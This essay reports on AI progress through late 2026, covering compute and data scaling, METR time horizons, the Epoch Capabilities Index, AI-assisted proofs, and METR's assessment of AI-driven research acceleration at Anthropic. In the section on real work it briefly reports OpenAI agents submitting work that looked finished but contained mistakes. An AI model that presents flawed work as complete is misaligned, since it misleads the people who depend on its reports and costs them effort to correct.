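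Both turned less favourable in November. Anthropic, which had gone public a week earlier at $83 a share, was trading at about $77 on 24 November. The next day SoftBank, a large technology investor, fell by nearly 15% and the data-centre company CoreWeave by more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. It is hard to tell how much of this reflected lost confidence in AI, because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned and returned, Washington had proposed new tariffs, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. A long period of expensive borrowing would matter more than a fall in share prices, which can recover within a week. But it might take a couple of years to affect training runs, since companies will probably finish most of the sites they have already started.

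### Will developers run out of text?

The amount people write does not grow fivefold each year. Researchers led by Pablo Villalobos at Epoch AI estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. According to Longterm Wiki, the group projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

As a rough check, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, which is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level around the start of 2028. They would run out of data sooner if they trained smaller models for longer, and later if they put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4.

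Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times helps almost as much as adding fresh text, after which the benefit fades. But the estimate of 300 trillion already allows for some repetition, so reusing text doesn't add much to it.

Synthetic data could add far more. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic calculates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than existed. He adds that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a model's underlying abilities. The believer replies that reinforcement learning would make up for the shortage of data once models could sometimes solve hard problems.

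The believer has turned out to be right about mathematics and code. OpenAI's models now produce new mathematical results, even though no company has come within a factor of a million of 10³⁵ FLOP. The sceptic's worry about data still applies in fields where no program can check the answer.

### Effective compute

A developer can also improve a model by finding a method that needs less compute to reach the same result. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method, so it includes both kinds of gain. If a company uses five times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, it can train a model that would have taken 5 × 3 = 15 times last year's compute with last year's methods.

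Researchers agree much less about efficiency than about physical compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates near the low end. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Amodei guessed fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues got threefold from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a 60-fold gain, though some capability levels in the same analysis give 16-fold to 26-fold.

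| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute a year, if physical compute grows 5x | The same, if it grows 2.5x | Years to a thousandfold gain (5x / 2.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 7.5x | 2.6 / 3.4 |
| 16x | 80x | 40x | 1.6 / 1.9 |
| 60x | 300x | 150x | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Halving the growth factor of physical compute delays a thousandfold gain by about ten months at the low end, but by only about two months at the high end. Someone who believes the 60-fold figure therefore has little reason to worry about chips.

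However, the high figure measures how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls. A company that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and aim at well-known benchmarks, but the company in front has no stronger model to copy. Multiplying 5 by 60 therefore probably exaggerates progress at the frontier, and 15-fold is the safer starting point, though it is still uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

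Part of this progress comes from better text. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a small-scale study that compared each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Most of the gain came from the text.

Better chips and methods have together lowered the price customers pay for a given level of performance. According to Epoch AI, that price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But the cost of training new models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year.

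### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues work out how slower growth in compute would affect AI agents. They use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

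They first estimate how the horizon depends on effective compute, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The horizon rises roughly as effective compute to the power 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold a year and double about every seven months, the rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

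They also assume that better methods come from experiments, which need compute too, and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, slower growth in compute also slows the improvement in methods, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under the model, agents would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

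The model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI without more compute, so it can't be evidence against one. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still slows growth in the horizon by about 45%. A small flattening among the largest models matters more. If it reflects diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. The model's dates may be too late, because it starts from the steady trend up to 2025, and Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of capability had accelerated.

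Even if spending on chips stopped growing, each year's purchases would still provide about 49% more computing power than the previous year's. If training compute grew at that rate and methods still became three times as efficient every year, the horizon would double about once a year. If improvement in methods slowed along with growth in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, each doubling would take a little over two years.

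## What can AI systems do now, and does it carry over to real work?

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and to the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research that take a developer anywhere from about a second to many hours. METR set each task's length by timing skilled people who knew the field but had no background in the particular problem. It counted only successful attempts, although many people failed. METR calculated that its average human tester would have a horizon of only about an hour if scored in the same way as models.

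METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. For a task of length t, the chance is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours and its 80% horizon is four hours. The model itself may spend only twenty minutes on a 16-hour task.

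The example is close to METR's results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. It gave no upper figure because its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, as it warned in May. The writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon as about four hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critical essay from November 2026.

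According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A strong model passes nearly all of these, so there are few failures from which to estimate its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

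Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. In November 2026, METR's researchers still described the problem as growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports both trends.

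### One score from many tests

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' scores on dozens of existing tests, without timing people on the tasks. Comparing those scores directly is difficult because old models fail nearly every question on new tests, and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this that relies on models that have taken more than one test. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results can be used to compare A with C.

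Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a test is

σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If s is 2, a model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below it scores 12%. A program searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The ECI uses the same method with newer data and a different scale.

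Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. By late November, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Gaps of two points may not mean much, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154.0, with an error range from 151.5 to 158.4.

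A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. When Lee used only mathematics tests, Astra scored a record 170. On software tests it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1.

Models that score high on Ho and colleagues' scale tend to have long time horizons. The score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and their formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. But the two measures rely on similar kinds of task, nearly all well specified, so although their agreement is a good sign that each measures something real, it is very weak evidence about other kinds of work.

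Equal gains in ECI points may also not represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show which model is better but not how much better. A bookkeeping system that improves from 40% to 60% accuracy still needs someone to check every entry, but one that improves from 99% to 99.99% might not, even though its score rose by less than one percentage point.

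### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the test after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 had shrunk from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

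Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost as quickly. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% in September for Astra. Astra also scored 99.9% when connected to the games through software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher score is also useful because people use models together with software, and better software can sometimes add as much as a better model.

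Since September, companies have moved on to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Many people consider the result credible, but it has not been formally recognized yet. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI followed the same route he and Levent Alpöge had been taking with AI tools. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into its products, which the company strongly denies.

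Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function have a real part of one half. If true, it would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes his announcement that "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

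Checkers had to establish that each step was valid and that the last line stated the Riemann hypothesis, not an easier claim. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several proof checkers, some written by other people in other programming languages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. He found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

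After these checks, it would be odd to call the proof a mere claim. But no human yet fully understands it, said James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi reported on 26 November that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That should make it easier to understand.

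It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge, an expert who had worked with the model for months, steered the project towards a promising approach. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him and used mathematics he had not mastered. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that hundreds of other long-standing open problems have also been solved since September, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof OpenAI announced on 6 October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford called that proof "a colossal shock" and the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

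Few human activities have a checker like Lean, which can easily reject a million bad proofs and accept a correct one that nobody understands. The Riemann proof is therefore extremely strong evidence of what AI can do when checking is easy and reliable, but we can't infer from it how well the same system would run a hospital's accounts.

### Software and the use of computers

Like mathematics, code can be checked automatically, but tests may miss a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain. The economic stakes are larger than in mathematics, because software developers are numerous and well paid, and because AI research is largely programming.

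One of METR's longer tasks, a fair example of what current systems can attempt, is to write code that matches payments and avoids duplicates when payments arrive from different time zones in different currencies. Its instructions are 3,000 words long. People took nearly 24 hours on average, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, it should succeed at tasks of this length nearly half the time, perhaps more often.

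Individual users sometimes report larger gains. TheZvi mentions Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with 70 hours of his own screen time. According to an estimate from Fable, the work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000, but nobody has checked this by doing the work the old way.

Agents also do computer work other than coding, such as operating a browser or looking after a long calculation on a remote machine. Shopping through agents grew 80-fold in three months, according to TheZvi, though from a tiny base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026)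 adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

All of this work takes place inside one of the world's leading AI companies, with its best tools, and even there the range from 25% to 79% is too wide to describe with a single horizon.

### Why success on tests might not carry over

Benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. METR gave its tasks a "messiness" score out of 16, with points for features such as unclear feedback and information the worker has to find. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found broadly similar trends on its tidier and messier tasks, but even the messier ones were fairly tidy. Few, if any, of METR's tasks required dealing with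 other people.

Marcus and Davis object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Counting the words in a long passage takes a person a long time, but ordinary software has done it almost perfectly for decades. They argue that one could assemble two sets of tasks, one taking people an average of 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, on which GPT-4 would do equally well. They are right that a model's time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Yet successive models have improved fairly steadily on METR's tasks, which would be surprising if human time were unrelated to difficulty for AI.

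Developers may also be improving mainly the skills they can check. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all three dominated by mathematics and programming. It did not find faster progress on the fourth, WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, though it also has little early data for that test.

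Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of the ECI.

### Sixteen minutes or sixteen hours?

Naam makes the most specific version of this argument. He uses OpenAI's data on its researchers' use of agents, and similar data that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon, to estimate how long a task can be before success drops below 80%. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For comparison, he converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons. These are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long as Google's (roughly six hours).

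The 16-minute horizon already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raises OpenAI's success rates before calculating it, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests and the tools that agents rely on sometimes break.

Such adjustments greatly affect the 80% horizon. The model in the earlier example has horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%. If 10% of its tasks are impossible for anyone, its 80% horizon falls to two hours. If 15% are impossible, it falls to one hour, and if 20% are, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling only to about 11 hours when 15% of tasks are impossible. Naam says that his overall conclusions hold despite the uncertainty, but the 80% horizon is too sensitive to support a precise ratio.

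OpenAI's published rates allow a rough calculation at both levels. The table's estimates come from a logistic curve through OpenAI's two rates for each month, and they treat the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimated success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| OpenAI's estimated success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
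| Calculated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck because the calculation leaves out his adjustments. The task length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat faster than METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. The length at 80% success grew by less than a third. Naam, who looks at 80%, finds that progress on real work lags far behind the forecasts, but someone who looked at 50% could use the same rates to argue that it is keeping up reasonably well.

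Agents seem to be improving faster at long tasks than at avoiding failures on short ones. Some of those failures may come from vague requests, missing permissions or knowledge that only a colleague has, problems that have little to do with a task's length.

Part of Naam's gap may also come from whose working time each estimate uses. METR's testers were new to the problem, while an OpenAI researcher has often worked with the same code for months. Naam notes that such an expert can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are based on such experts and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. Even then, an agent that handles an afternoon's work on a benchmark could handle only an hour of comparable work in an office.

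The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in either direction. METR gives every model the same tasks, chosen in advance, while OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give their agents. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also learn what agents do well and stop giving them other tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for part of its reported gains, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

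An 80% success rate is also not the right threshold for every purpose. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time is worth having if its failures are easy to notice and correct, but many are not. TechRadar describes agents at OpenAI submitting work that looked finished but contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

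Success on well-specified tasks seems to be a decent guide to the direction of progress on messier work. As test scores rose during 2026, OpenAI's agents also became much more successful at real research tasks. But test scores are a poor guide to how much work an organisation can hand over without checking. Even at 50% success, the task length calculated for OpenAI in October is only about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for a model it had tested in March. The gap between test results and real work could easily be larger outside software and AI research, where feedback is slower and developers have done less targeted training, but there is very little good data.

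METR has piloted a better way to measure at least part of this. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own working time to make an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could save the easy jobs for the better model. But a computer can measure a script's running time automatically, so this was still a well-specified task.

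A more informative trial would draw tasks at random from a company's ordinary workload and assign some to agents and others to employees who know the code. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The trial would also need to count the hours people later spent on repairs. If agents did nearly as well there as on METR's tasks of the same length, timing and selection would explain most of Naam's gap. If they did much worse, forecasters would need to discount benchmark horizons heavily when predicting effects on jobs.

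## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and its use of AI is probably the main reason. Both conclusions come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outsiders unprecedented access to its data. The evidence for the doubling is fairly good, at least on well-specified tasks, but the evidence that AI use is the main cause is weaker and only partly public.

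Speeding up AI research could have larger consequences than speeding up accounting, because faster research yields better AI, which then speeds up research again. This research feedback loop could keep accelerating progress or fade, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and the company's spending on AI agents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld data METR wanted in a few cases. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*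 (Brinsa, 2026).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so a year at the later rate brings roughly as much progress as two years at the earlier one.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index turns test results into points. Such an index relies on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR tried other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for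 a doubling.

Three unreleased Anthropic models make a lasting increase in the rate of progress look more likely. Anthropic trained them between the summer and October, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Without them, the results could be explained by a single large step at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress. However, these are only three models over a few months, and a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the increase look larger than it is.

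Based on the index and other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They disagreed among themselves, and they were less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. METR notes that the index could exaggerate the gains because it favours tasks that are easy to check, but that it has also sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

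### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and subjectively estimates that AI's share then grew to about 80% by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

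The 80% also has to be converted into a speedup before anyone can compare it with other claims. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The speedup would be about 1.2 times if the pace had risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it had risen to 3. Staff already used some AI before October 2025, so the full effect compared with having no AI would be somewhat larger.

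A new training method could also speed up progress for a while without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, some months before the first reasoning model, so part of the doubling could come from the switch to reasoning models.

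The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the change. Steadily rising spending would explain why models keep getting better, but spending would have to rise faster than before to explain an acceleration. That may have happened at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in staff, data or computers for experiments. No one can cleanly separate the effect of spending from the effect of AI, because companies have to pay for the compute their AI agents run on.

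Industry-wide revenue doesn't settle this either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

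Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI played a smaller role in OpenAI's recent gains than METR thinks it played in Anthropic's. AI's role may differ between the two companies, or Pachocki and METR, both well informed, may be making different guesses about something nobody knows how to measure well.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

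Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, because a rival that learned which uses of AI helped most could copy them. But METR acknowledges that readers must now rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

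There are some reasons to give that judgement weight. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, because ideas tend to get harder to find and past progress relied on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to produce one. However, the researchers who saw the full evidence still found several plausible ways to read it, so publishing all of it might not settle the question.

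### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's public estimates have risen in recent months. In August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 and found no sustained doubling. It estimated 1.7 in the corresponding document for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

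The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

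People who argue over "a factor of 2" don't always mean the same thing. Benzinga describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison between research with AI and research without it, while METR's headline figure compares Anthropic now with Anthropic in the past. Both sides could be right. If research has become twice as fast and AI caused 80% of that doubling, AI's own contribution is a factor of only about 1.7.

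The number matters because Anthropic has promised to watch for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

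Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the result.

Even if the 26% figure is correct, it would not explain a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Most of the gain would have to come from people working faster with AI's help. Staff similarly told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, though they described early signs of larger autonomous contributions.

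OpenAI's figures also suggest that its research still depends on people. The company's agents succeed at fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. In September, when OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

### Why staff feel twelve times faster

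Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls about how much AI models raised their productivity. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

Even an accurate answer would not measure how fast the company's models improve. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, her project still takes 54% as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. She may also do far more of the work that AI speeds up, but not all of the extra work will be useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up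 and now try many more ideas.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust emoji polls.

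Repeating such a trial has become difficult. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding some tasks back from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thought its newer estimates of the speedup were likely too low.

Better survey questions might help a little. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The two can easily differ. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time she once needed for one is ten times as fast at making charts, but if she needed only two, the other eight add nothing. METR still regards surveys as flawed, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

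Anthropic has relied on staff surveys to argue that its models were safe. Its February risk report used one to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests. It objected, however, that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could automate all of the work.

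Anthropic suggested that a Mythos model made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one, including thinking and meetings as well as coding. It says that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have had this effect.

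### What more code can show

Records of merged code don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

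Suppose, as a simple case, that coding and other work have equal weight in research, so that output equals √(coding × other work). With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If coding has a weight of only a quarter, the factor is 8^¼, or about 1.7. The gain also depends on whether the extra code serves equally good ideas. A reader who replied to Kwa wrote that his team can now test product ideas more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before.

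METR has tried to measure the value of AI's research ideas directly by comparing how much money an agent and a person would each need to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people now need roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% improvement, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail.

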